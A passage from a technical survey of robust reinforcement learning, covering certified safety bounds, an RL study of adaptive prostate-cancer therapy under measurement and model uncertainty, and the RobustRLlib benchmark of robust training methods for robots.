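A certified return limits the number of accidents only through the reward function. In Everett and colleagues' pedestrian simulation, an average reward of 0.7 could come from a robot that never collides but fails to arrive in 30% of runs, or from one that hits the pedestrian in 24% of runs and arrives in the rest. A larger penalty for collisions would separate the two cases better. With a penalty of 10, an average of 0.7 would mean collisions in at most 2.7% of runs. But a larger penalty also changes what the agent learns and may make it too cautious to be useful.

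The designer can avoid this trade-off by certifying safety as a separate event. Kumar and colleagues' formula works for any yes-or-no outcome of a run, including "no collision". If a smoothed agent avoids collisions in 99% of unattacked runs and the budget is half of $\sigma$, it avoids them in at least 96.6% of attacked ones, whatever the reward function. CAROL's boxes could serve the same purpose, because they contain every state that an attack can lead to in the model. If no box overlaps a forbidden region and the model's errors stay within their limit, no attack can cause an accident within the certified horizon.

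The two certificates can also differ in strength. An operator may accept a weak guarantee on travel time but insist on a strong one against collisions. The operator still needs both, because a robot that never moves may pass the safety test.

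## Prostate cancer treatment with inexact blood tests and an inexact tumour model

Certified bounds such as CAROL's become poor after 10 or 20 steps, so researchers mostly have to rely on tests for longer problems. Tests can also show whether training against one kind of error protects an agent against the other. In October 2026, Xie, Wang and colleagues examined this for a prostate cancer drug in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*. Their agent decides every month whether to give the drug. It observes a blood test that only roughly reflects tumour size, and it learns in a simulator whose parameters come from 32 patients.

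### Adaptive therapy

A tumour usually contains some cells that resist the drug. Continuous treatment removes the sensitive cells, and the resistant ones then grow without competition. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive, so they keep competing with the resistant cells for space and nutrients.

*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot trial with 17 men. Doctors measured prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that rises with the amount of cancer. Under a rule called AT50, they paused the drug abiraterone when PSA fell below half its pretreatment value and resumed it when PSA returned to the full pretreatment value. The median time until the cancer progressed was 33.5 months, compared with 14.3 months in 16 men on continuous treatment.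 The men on AT50 took no abiraterone for 46% of their time in the trial.

The men in the comparison group had chosen continuous treatment themselves. After an early report on 11 patients, Mistry (2021) objected in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial* that the two groups might have differed in prognosis from the start. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) agreed in *Response to Mistry* that the controls were imperfect and described the trial as a proof of concept. A randomised comparison, ANZUP's *ANZadapt*, is in follow-up, with results due in 2027.

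### Two competing populations of cells

The simulator uses the model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their patients. Let $S$ and $R$ be the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, and let $u$ be 1 during treatment and 0 during a pause. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=r_S S\Big(1-\frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-\lambda u)}\Big),\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=r_R R\Big(1-\frac{\alpha S+R}{\kappa}\Big).$$

The capacity $\kappa$ is the largest number of cells that the available space and nutrients can support. Treatment lowers this capacity by 95% for sensitive cells ($\lambda=0.95$) and does not affect resistant cells directly. When the tumour is far below capacity, sensitive cells grow by about 2.1% a day and resistant cells by 1.2%. The competition parameter $\alpha$ measures how strongly a sensitive cell slows the growth of resistant cells.

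The success of adaptive therapy depends heavily on $\alpha$. If sensitive cells fill 30% of the capacity and resistant cells 1%, the resistant cells shrink by about 1% a day during a pause when $\alpha=6$, but grow by about 0.5% a day when $\alpha=2$. Zhang and colleagues assumed $\alpha=2$ before the trial and obtained 6 from the data afterwards. They fitted one value for all patients, although the model matched three of them poorly.

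### The patient as a hidden context

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, define a contextual MDP as a collection of MDPs with the same states and actions. A hidden variable, the context, determines which of them applies and stays fixed during a run. Their example is a website that has to infer a visitor's age or interests from the pages the visitor opens. For Xie and colleagues, the context $c$ is the patient, described by the initial numbers of both kinds of cell, the competition parameter, and a factor $\beta$ that scales both growth rates. The policy should maximise the average over the population $\mathcal D$ of patients,

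$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{c\sim\mathcal D}\big[J(\pi;c)\big],$$

where $J(\pi;c)$ is the number of months patient $c$ completes before progression, up to a limit of 65. A hidden-model POMDP also has a fixed hidden model, but there the designer maximises the worst case instead of the average.

The policy sees only the ratio of the current PSA to its pretreatment value. In the model, this equals the ratio of tumour sizes and does not reveal how many cells are resistant, although the history of tests contains this information. For example, suppose two tumours each fill 30% of the capacity, one with 1% resistant cells and the other with 30%. After one month of treatment, the equations give PSA ratios of 32% and 48%, so AT50 pauses treatment for both patients. If treatment continued for a second month, the first ratio would fall to 23% but the second would stay at 48%, because the growth of resistant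 cells would offset the loss of sensitive ones.

The learned policy is therefore a recurrent network. Xie and colleagues trained it with PPO over 2,000 updates, each using 512 new simulated patients. Every policy had to treat at the first visit and whenever measured PSA was at or above its pretreatment value.

They also proved two bounds on the number of simulated patients needed for a policy to work on new ones, but neither is informative here. The first grows with the number of possible histories, which is about $10^{39}$ over 65 months even if each test has only two possible results. The second assumes that a small change in the patient's parameters changes the expected result only slightly. Xie and colleagues prove this for models whose transition probabilities vary gradually with the parameters, as measured by total variation. Their tumour model is deterministic, so two slightly different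 patients move with certainty to different next states, and the total-variation distance between their transition distributions is 1.

The experiments give better evidence. On 1,000 new simulated patients, the policy trained in the nominal model averaged 50.35 months without progression, compared with 29.58 for AT50 and 15.81 for continuous treatment. On the 32 patients from the trial data, it averaged 48.43 months. A policy trained on a broad artificial population constructed without those 32 patients did equally well, averaging 48.59 months.

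### What counts as progression

The learned policy gave the drug in 30.3% of months and AT50 gave it in 28.7%, so the learned policy's advantage did not come from more treatment. It started and stopped the drug more often, averaging 12.9 courses of treatment against 6.2 for AT50.

The patient with 1% resistant cells shows why this helps. AT50 pauses treatment after the first month, and the next three tests show 52%, 82% and 123% of the pretreatment value. AT50 does not restart treatment at 82%, and a month later the tumour has passed 120%, which Xie and colleagues define as progression. Continuous treatment would have kept the same tumour below 120% for more than a year. In the simulations, AT50 harmed 28.4% of patients, meaning that they progressed more than three months earlier than under continuous treatment. The share was highest, at 39.9%, among the third of patients with the fewest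 resistant cells.

The result depends on counting tumour growth during a pause in treatment as progression. When Xie and colleagues counted growth as progression only if it occurred under treatment, AT50 reached 52.60 months and a newly trained policy reached 53.79. The learned policy's advantage over AT50 fell from about 21 months to about one. It did no better than a simple rule that treats only when necessary, which also reached 53.79 months.

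Xie and colleagues defend the stricter definition by arguing that a tumour of this size puts the patient at risk whether or not treatment is paused. However, the pilot trial used a more lenient definition. Patients whose scans showed progression during a pause restarted abiraterone and could return to the adaptive schedule if they responded. The 21-month advantage is therefore not a prediction for a trial that uses the more lenient definition.

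### Errors in the blood test

To simulate inexact tests, Xie and colleagues added an error to the logarithm of the PSA ratio:

$$y_t=\log\frac{B_t}{B_0}+\delta_t,\qquad |\delta_t|\le0.2,$$

where $B_t=S_t+R_t$ is the tumour size at visit $t$. They drew each error independently and uniformly from the permitted range, so a reading can be up to 18% too low or 22% too high. A tumour at 120% of its original size can then read as 98%, which is too low to force a restart.

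| Policy | Exact tests: months | Exact tests: harmed | Inexact tests: months | Inexact tests: harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | – | 15.81 | – |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 28.4% | 16.46 | 43.8% |
| Trained in the nominal model | 50.35 | 0.2% | 32.96 | 14.4% |
| Trained with test errors | 45.94 | 0.1% | 44.49 | 2.0% |

Training with errors loses 4.4 months if the tests are exact and gains 11.5 months if they are inexact. It is therefore better on average if more than about 28% of patients have tests this inexact.

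Xie and colleagues chose the size of the errors to match a published finding that two consecutive PSA results must differ by about 19% before the change exceeds normal variation. But that figure applies to the difference between two tests, while the simulation adds a separate error to each test. Two simulated tests of an unchanged tumour therefore differ by more than 19% in over a quarter of cases, which is more noise than normal variation alone would produce.

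In another respect the errors are too easy to handle, because they are independent and a policy with memory can average them out. Averaging four tests of an unchanged tumour halves the typical error, but it does not remove an error that persists. For example, an error in the pretreatment test shifts every later ratio in the same direction. PSA can also deviate from tumour size for long periods. Browning, Crossley and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty*, fitted a model with persistent errors to the records of 73 patients from an older trial. In a simulation with one patient's parameters, PSA stayed about 20% too low for several months while the tumour did not change.

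Despite such errors, AT50 delayed progression in about 95% of Browning and colleagues' simulated cases that progressed at all. The definition of progression probably explains much of the contrast with Xie and colleagues' results. Browning and colleagues count only growth under treatment, so a late restart does not count against AT50. Their tumour model is also different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of persistent errors.

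### Nature chooses the tumour's parameters

To handle errors in the tumour model, Xie and colleagues set up a game between the policy and nature, following *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026). They drew 32 pairs of multipliers for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at random and kept them fixed. The multipliers let $\alpha$ range from about 2 to 18 and change the growth rates by up to about 28%. Each month, nature picks the pair with probability $\rho$, and otherwise it is drawn at random from the 32. Nature's choice can depend on the latest test result and the previous treatment, but not on the treatment the policy is about to choose.

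The radius $\rho$ is thus the expected share of months that nature controls. The patient's parameters can differ from month to month, as they might if the tumour develops new resistance during treatment.

Nature is a second recurrent network, and training alternates between four updates to nature and one update to the policy. To evaluate each finished policy, Xie and colleagues trained a new opponent against it. The table gives the average number of months without progression.

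| Months controlled by nature | Trained in the nominal model | Robust, trained at 10% | Robust, trained at 25% | Robust, trained at 50% | AT50 | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 50.35 | 48.13 | 48.77 | 48.45 | 29.58 | 15.81 |
| 0% | 45.74 | 53.45 | 53.31 | 53.07 | 19.04 | 16.11 |
| 10% | 44.20 | 51.20 | 51.06 | 50.88 | 19.13 | 16.04 |
| 25% | 39.12 | 46.49 | 46.57 | 46.50 | 17.92 | 15.68 |
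| 50% | 30.98 | 37.88 | 38.44 | 39.72 | 15.51 | 14.56 |
| 100% | 17.46 | 23.38 | 23.26 | 25.08 | 11.65 | 12.72 |

The robust policies lose only 1.6 to 2.2 months in the nominal model but gain about 7 to 9 months when nature controls up to half of the months. They also harm far fewer patients. When nature controls every month, the nominally trained policy harms 29.1% of patients and the robust ones at most 0.6%.

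Much of the benefit remains without an opponent. At 0%, where the parameters vary purely by chance, the robust policies already lead by more than 7 months. They also score higher than in the nominal model, because the random multipliers strengthen competition on average. The nominally trained policy does worse in these easier conditions, so it must have adapted too closely to a single pair of parameters.

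Xie and colleagues repeated the tests with 32 new pairs of multipliers. When nature controlled a quarter of the months, the robust policies kept their lead, with about 47 months against 39.30. When it controlled every month, the best robust policy reached 20.13 months against 17.44, a lead of 2.7 months, down from 7.6 in the earlier tests. Some of the protection against the strongest opponent was therefore specific to the pairs used in training. Because the opponent is learned, all these scores are only upper estimates of the robust values.

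### How far protection carries over

Xie and colleagues also tested each protected policy against the error it had not met in training.

| Policy | Inexact tests | Nature controls 0% | Nature controls 25% | Nature controls 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the nominal model | 32.96 | 45.74 | 39.12 | 17.46 |
| Trained with test errors | 44.49 | 47.15 | 40.91 | 18.80 |
| Robust, trained at 25% | 38.65 | 53.31 | 46.57 | 23.26 |

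Training against changes in the tumour gained 5.7 months under test errors, about half the 11.5 months gained by training with test errors directly. Training with test errors gave only about a fifth to a quarter of the possible protection against changes in the tumour. Even this small gain is uncertain when nature has full control, because the scores overlap. The three nominally trained policies, which differed only in their random seeds, scored between 14.87 and 21.53 months, and the three trained with test errors scored between 17.11 and 20.29.

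One plausible reason for the transfer is that both errors can let a tumour grow more during a pause than the policy allows for. A policy that restarts treatment earlier leaves a margin for both errors. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The results for the 32 fitted patients make it doubtful that protection always carries over better in one direction. The policies had learned on the broad population, in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also differ between patients. With nature in full control, the policy trained with test errors scored 22.04 months, compared with 20.03 to 21.18 for the robust policies and 13.64 for the nominally trained one. With inexact tests, the policy trained with test errors scored 42.08, compared with about 32 to 33 for the robust policies.

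Xie and colleagues recommend training policies against changes in the tumour by default, and adding blood test errors where these are a concern. They neither trained nor evaluated a policy with both at once. The combination could be worse than either error alone, because a policy needs accurate blood tests to detect that a tumour has changed.

### Errors outside the equations

No patient has been treated under any of these policies. In the simulator, nature can change $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but not the equations, which assume that abiraterone has no direct effect on resistant cells. Browning and colleagues examined the case where a drug does slow these cells. A model with a single growth rate for resistant cells can still fit the data well. But the fitted rate is an average of the rates with and without the drug, weighted by the share of time on treatment, so it is wrong for a different schedule.

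Zhang and colleagues estimated the growth of resistant cells from patients on continuous treatment. If the drug halves that growth, then under a policy that treats in 30% of months, resistant cells would grow, relative to sensitive ones, about 1.7 times as fast as estimated. None of nature's 32 choices includes such an error, because $\beta$ scales both growth rates together.

The reward also ignores the risk of new metastases, because it treats all tumours below 120% of their original size alike. Browning and colleagues assumed that this risk rises with the surface area of the tumour. For one patient, AT50 almost certainly delayed progression, but it had only about a 27% chance of delaying the first new metastasis. The 27% figure depends on an assumed rate of metastasis, and adaptive therapy could be the better choice if the true rate is low.

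## The RobustRLlib benchmark: trained robustness under common disturbances

Xie and colleagues tested one robust training method on one simulated disease. Robotics researchers have developed many such methods, but each group has usually tested its own on different tasks and errors. In *RobustRLlib* (October 2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues ran 20 learning algorithms on a common set of disturbances and tried several on harder robot tasks. Most of the robust methods prepare an agent for wrong dynamics, meaning real transition probabilities that differ from the simulator's.

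### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomization draws new physical parameters for the simulator, such as masses and friction, at the start of each training run. It maximises the average return over these draws, while worst-case training maximises the smallest return. These are the same two aims as in the tiger problem.

Suppose a walking robot may carry a light, medium or heavy load, all equally likely. A fast gait earns rewards of 100, 100 and 20 with these loads, and a slow gait earns 70, 70 and 65. Domain randomization favors the fast gait because its average reward is higher (73 against 68), although the robot often falls under the heavy load. Worst-case training favors the slow gait because its lowest reward is higher (65 against 20).

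Domain randomization assumes that the real system resembles some of the simulated ones and that the designer has chosen sensible parameter ranges. Since the parameters stay fixed during a run, a policy with memory can infer them, as in a hidden-model POMDP. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), theorists have bounded the performance lost in moving from uniformly randomized simulators to reality. They have also proved that domain randomization eventually uses data as efficiently as possible on linear systems.

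### An opponent that pushes the robot

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second agent to apply limited forces to chosen parts of the robot's body. This adversary earns reward when the robot does badly. The two agents take turns training, as in ATLA.

The designer has to assume that real errors act like such forces. This is often reasonable. For example, an extra kilogram on a robot's torso pulls it down with about 10 newtons. The designer must also choose where the adversary may push and how hard. In Chen and colleagues' Hopper task, the adversary could apply 5 newtons to the foot of a one-legged robot.

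Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, explain why this training is often unstable. An adversary that faces no penalty for large forces keeps increasing them, and the robot stops improving because nothing it does works. They instead let the two agents compete over the ratio

$$\frac{\text{accumulated cost to the robot}}{\text{accumulated squared force}}.$$

If the adversary pushes 10% harder, the squared force rises by 21%, so the adversary benefits only if the robot's cost rises by more than 21%. On a simulated double pendulum, this method had the lowest cost at every force tested, including one beyond the training limit. It also had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of changed masses, although the adversary never changed the masses during training. The advantage was smaller on a single pendulum, where an uncontrolled adversary does less harm. The ratio of cost to squared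 force resembles the one in H-infinity control, but Lee and Lee prove no comparable guarantee.

### Pessimistic models learned from records

Offline learning uses only recorded data, with no simulator to randomise. RAMBO (2022) uses these data to train a set of neural networks that predict the next state. While the policy trains on short runs generated by the networks, RAMBO alters them to make the policy's outcomes worse, and a second training term keeps their predictions close to the recorded data. ROMB uses similar adversarial training. PLR-PVL trains the policy on whichever of its learned models generates the future with the largest error in the agent's value estimates, and does not alter the models. RFQI applies a worst-case backup to the recorded transitions and needs no learned model of the next state.

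All four assume that the real system stays close to the one that produced the data. If the records contain no falls, a learned model has little basis for predicting what happens after a fall.

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where there are many records from an inaccurate simulator and few from the real robot. Its method, DROCO, trains a set of models on the real records. For each simulator record, every model predicts where the real robot would have ended up, and DROCO learns from the prediction with the lowest value.

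In one test on the running robot HalfCheetah, mildly restricting the joints cut DROCO's score by 19.3%, from 67.4 to 54.4, while two competing methods lost more than half of theirs. A mild change of body shape, which was absent from the training data, cut DROCO's score by 42.1% and the competitors' scores by 62.4% and 78.9%. DROCO's caution lowers its score on the unchanged robot, where one competitor scored 79.6 to DROCO's 67.4.

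### The disturbances and the scoring

Chen and colleagues' main comparison covers six standard algorithms and 14 robust ones. They trained each with five random seeds, almost always in the nominal environment or the method's own variations of it, and then froze the policy. Every policy ran for 20 episodes under each disturbance. The score sets a low reference return to 0 and a high one to 100:

$$S=100\,\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}.$$

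On Hopper, a score of 0 means a return equal to a random policy's and 100 means a return equal to an expert's, so 10 points equal about 325 units of return.

The benchmark has 273 configurations. The main comparison uses 220 of them, which change one factor at a time on tasks such as walking, opening a door, crossing a maze and driving. On the walking tasks, gravity is 10% too weak or too strong at the first of four levels and 40% at the fourth. A second test has 44 configurations that separate sensor, action, dynamics and timing errors. The remaining nine belong to tests that also combine several errors.

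### An advantage that halves

The robust methods scored higher than the standard ones at every disturbance level, but their average lead shrank from 10.3 points at the first level to 5.1 at the fourth. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew. Halving every score would also halve the lead, so the smaller lead does not show that robust training loses its effect faster than standard training.

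The lead also does not measure the effect of robust training alone, because a robust method usually modifies an existing algorithm and some of those algorithms are better than others. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each method with its base algorithm where they could. The table gives the gains in points, with 95% intervals for the comparison with the base algorithm.

| Kind of method | Gain over average of standard algorithms | Gain over own base algorithm |
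|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule (such as ATLA) | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Online, changed simulator (domain randomization, RARL) | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, changed data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, generated futures (such as ROMB, PLR-PVL) | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

The methods that generate futures have the largest lead over the standard algorithms, but most of that lead comes from the strong base they share. Their gain over that base could be due to chance. In the last column, the values in the third and fourth rows each come from a single method. RAMBO is excluded from that column because it has no matching base in the benchmark.

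The mix of methods may also affect the overall lead. Six of the 14 robust methods learn online, compared with two of the six standard ones, and the online and offline tests used partly different tasks.

ATLA trained for about 5 million steps and its base algorithm, PPO, for 2 million, following the settings of the original studies. Some of ATLA's gain over PPO may therefore come from the longer training.

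On the walking robots, domain randomization had a different advantage because it varied gravity, body shape and motor strength during training, the same factors that the main test varies. But it varied them by at most 10%, and the test's changes soon exceeded that range. A wider range might have extended the gains to larger changes, though it would probably have somewhat reduced performance in the nominal environment.

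### Strength against errors a method was not built for

The 220 configurations change the physics or, in the mazes, the agent's actions. None of them corrupts the agent's observations, so the lead of 10.3 points is not evidence of robustness to state uncertainty. The second test, which has 44 configurations and uses only Hopper, does include sensor errors. Its disturbances include random noise, small attacks on the observations, weakened motors, pushes and delays of up to 16 milliseconds.

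Among the online methods, domain randomization did best against wrong dynamics and delayed actions. ATLA-SA, which combines ATLA with memory and the smoothness penalty, did best against errors in observations and in actions. Each method was designed for only one of the two kinds of error it did best against. RARL also targets wrong dynamics but did not do best against them. The best offline method varied with the kind of error. Chen and colleagues conclude that the kind of error a method is designed for does not reliably predict which kinds it handles well.

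That conclusion is a sound warning to test a method before relying on it, but one simulated robot is a narrow basis for ranking methods. The attacks on observations were gradient attacks, which tend to be weaker than the learned attackers in Andam and colleagues' retests. The benchmark's attack also requires a policy without memory. ATLA-SA has memory, so its result under attack may not be comparable with the others.

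Training with some disturbances can also protect against others outside robotics. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests language models that complete tasks by calling software tools. Reinforcement learning with varied disturbances closed about 27% of a small model's performance gap under runtime errors, although the training had included no such errors. *AgentRobustBench* attributes this to the model having learned to keep retrying. The same training did not help the model choose between tools with identical names.

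### Several errors at once

Real robots rarely face only one error at a time, so Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline method, RORL, on combinations of errors taken from two earlier robotics projects. RORL trains its policy and value estimates to change little when a recorded state is slightly altered. In the first task, Hopper has to keep moving, and in the second, an arm called Pusher has to push an object to a goal.

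| Error | Hopper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Friction 0.38–1.06 times normal, mass 0.81–1.17, motor strength 0.84–1.14, pushes of 119 newtons | Arm mass 0.03–32 times normal, object mass 0.11–3.8, joint damping 0.02–1,800, motor strength 0.18–5.7 |
| Actions | Random noise | None |
| Timing | Delay of one or two steps | Steps of random length |
| Observations | None | Noise of 12.5% of each measurement's usual spread |
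| Goal | None | Moved by 0.25 metres |

With all errors combined, both methods scored less than half of what they scored without disturbances, which was worse than with any single kind of error. Of the individual kinds, dynamics errors lowered scores the most on both tasks. On Hopper, timing errors were second and lowered the score by about two thirds, because a robot that corrects its balance too late falls. On Pusher, moving the goal was second and lowered the score by a quarter.

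This ranking depends on the sizes of the errors. Making an arm's joints up to 1,800 times stiffer than normal disrupts it much more than adding 12.5% sensor noise, so the test shows which part of each earlier project's list does the most harm, not that Pusher is inherently more sensitive to wrong dynamics than to wrong observations. Only the Pusher test combines errors in dynamics and observations, and testing two methods on one task is not enough to establish how those errors interact.

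### A humanoid and a drawer

For two harder simulated tasks, Chen and colleagues measured performance and safety separately. In the first, a Unitree G1 humanoid has to walk, and safety is the share of runs in which it stays upright for 20 seconds with its actions delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds. In the second, a Franka arm has to open a drawer without straining its joints, and each episode allows only a limited amount of motion near the joint limits.

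The two best-performing policies on the humanoid survived only about a quarter of the runs with delays. On the drawer, the policy trained with domain randomization succeeded in 99.6% of episodes but never stayed within its joint-limit budget. A policy trained with SPiDR succeeded equally often and stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes.

Domain randomization's objective contained no joint-limit cost, so the policy's score of 0% does not mean that it failed at something it was trained to do.

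Adding the cost to domain randomization is not enough, as *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains. A policy whose cost is 0 in three simulated models and 40 in a fourth has an average cost of 10. It meets a budget of 20 on average but breaks it if the fourth model is the true one. The expected cost on the real system satisfies

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le\mathbb E_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[W\big],$$

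where $C_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected cost in a simulator with parameters $\xi$, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real next states along the policy's path, and $L$ limits how fast the expected future cost changes with the state. Nobody can calculate the last term without data from the real system. SPiDR replaces it with a penalty proportional to how much several randomised simulators disagree about the next state. The agent then avoids situations where the simulators disagree.

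The method's safety theorem holds only if this penalty is at least as large as the true term. Disagreement among the simulators is a poor guide when they all share the same error. If none of them includes a cable that drags on the arm, for example, their predictions may match and all be wrong. In tests on two physical robots, As and colleagues found that SPiDR stayed within its cost limits without training on either robot.

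### A robot guided by camera images

The last task uses a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues trained one such model, π0.5, to insert a battery into a computer mouse using two robot arms, then applied eight disturbances in simulation. At the highest level tested, the model kept 95% of its normal performance under changed gravity but only 33% under image blur. Blur altered the images by 13%. A change of brightness altered them about seven times as much but did almost no harm, so the size of a change to an image is a poor measure of how much it harms performance.

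The experiment measured performance by how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, which is not the same as completing the task. A robot may take a slightly different path and still insert the battery, or follow the path closely and miss the slot by a millimetre. The experiment also tested only one model, which had no robust training, so it shows a weakness without testing a remedy.

Repairing the images before the policy acts on them may help. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on pairs of clean and damaged images. For each new image, the network picks one of several specialised repair networks. On a physical robot arm that had to place a cube and a cup, either artificial motion blur or real dim light with added noise cut the success rate from 100% to at most 10%. Repair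 raised the rate to between 75% and 95%, with 20 trials for each task and condition.

The policy stayed the same, so most of the failures came from damaged images. In simulation, the method kept 70% to 97% of normal performance under six kinds of image damage that it had not been trained on. However, the method cannot recover what a camera did not record, and a repair network may fill a gap with something plausible but false.

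### What an average score hides

A common benchmark can expose claims that depend on a favourable choice of opponent or task, as the comparison with base algorithms does for several offline methods. But an average over disturbances is never lower than the result under the worst of them, so it may overstate a policy's robust value but cannot understate it.

The ranking also depends on the tasks. Algorithms that reuse old experience did better on the walking robots, while those that learn only from recent runs did better in one of the mazes and in the driving game. An average dominated by other tasks could therefore mislead an engineer with a driving problem. Chen and colleagues calculated the published intervals by resampling the training seeds while keeping the tasks fixed, so the intervals show how the results might change if someone repeated the training, but not how a method would do on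 a new task.

The benchmark can also miss rare failures. Five seeds with 20 episodes each give 100 runs per condition. Even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%.

### Newer methods outside the benchmark

Two methods from 2026 address problems that the benchmark exposes. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, look for a middle way between averaging and the worst case. Their method, RAPO, trains on a set of simulators and gives more weight to those in which the current policy does badly. If simulator $k$ has an original weight $\rho_k$ and an estimated value $h_k$ for the policy, its new weight is

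$$w_k=\frac{\rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k}}{\sum_j\rho_j\,e^{-\beta h_j}},$$

where $\beta$ is as large as a limit on the KL divergence from the original weights allows. For the walking robot with three loads, a limit of 0.3 raises the weight of the heavy load from 33% to 71%. The value of the fast gait then drops from 73 to 43 and that of the slow gait only from 68 to 66, so training now favours the slow gait. The other loads still count, and a single extreme simulator cannot take over the training.

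RAPO also guards against unlucky outcomes at individual steps. It uses the formula from the storm problem for the worst case in a KL set. A small neural network predicts the best value of the formula's one free parameter, which avoids searching for it each time. On the two-legged Walker2d, RAPO performed about as well as ordinary PPO when masses, friction and motor strength stayed within 20% of normal, and much better beyond that range.

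A harder test used a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a cable along a set path. In training, the load weighed at most 0.25 kg and the cable was at most 0.5 metres long. In the test, both limits and the random forces on the aircraft were twice as large, and the sensors were noisy. The table gives the average distance from the path in flights that did not crash.

| Training method | Familiar loads | Heavier load | Crashes with heavier load |
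|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt (trains on the worst outcomes) | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO followed the path best under the new conditions and lost almost no performance under the old ones. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath report that they are based on 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. Even if RAPO did fly 20 times without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14%, so the results don't prove that it crashes less often than domain randomization.

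*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) describes a way to make an agent more robust after training. The agent must have learned a model of its environment, as CAROL's agents do. Before each action, the method tries many action sequences in this model. It shifts every predicted state, within a set radius, in the direction that most reduces the agent's estimate of its future return. The agent then takes the first action of the sequence that performs best under these shifts. A designer can change the radius at any time without retraining, and the agent's original policy does not change.

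The imagined runs may reach states where the model's predictions are unreliable. The program therefore stops a run when several versions of the model differ too much in their predictions of the next state. When Herremans and colleagues removed this rule, the agent did worse on Reacher, a simulated arm, than it did without any planning. With the rule, the method reduced the performance loss under every change they tested, namely mass and friction on Hopper, and damping and gear ratio on Reacher. Planning without the harmful shifts often brought no improvement, though it helped considerably on Reacher.

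The method has no formal guarantee. The agent never learned a robust value function, so the program shifts states to reduce the ordinary value instead. A state with a high ordinary value may still be dangerous under repeated disturbances.

It is also slow. On modern graphics processors, one decision took 14 to 24 milliseconds on Reacher and 90 to 150 on Hopper, where the plans were 20 steps long, half the recommended length. A control step on Hopper lasts 8 milliseconds, so a decision takes at least 11 steps. The simulator pauses during each decision, but a physical robot would keep moving. In Chen and colleagues' test, a delay of one or two steps reduced the score on Hopper by about two thirds.
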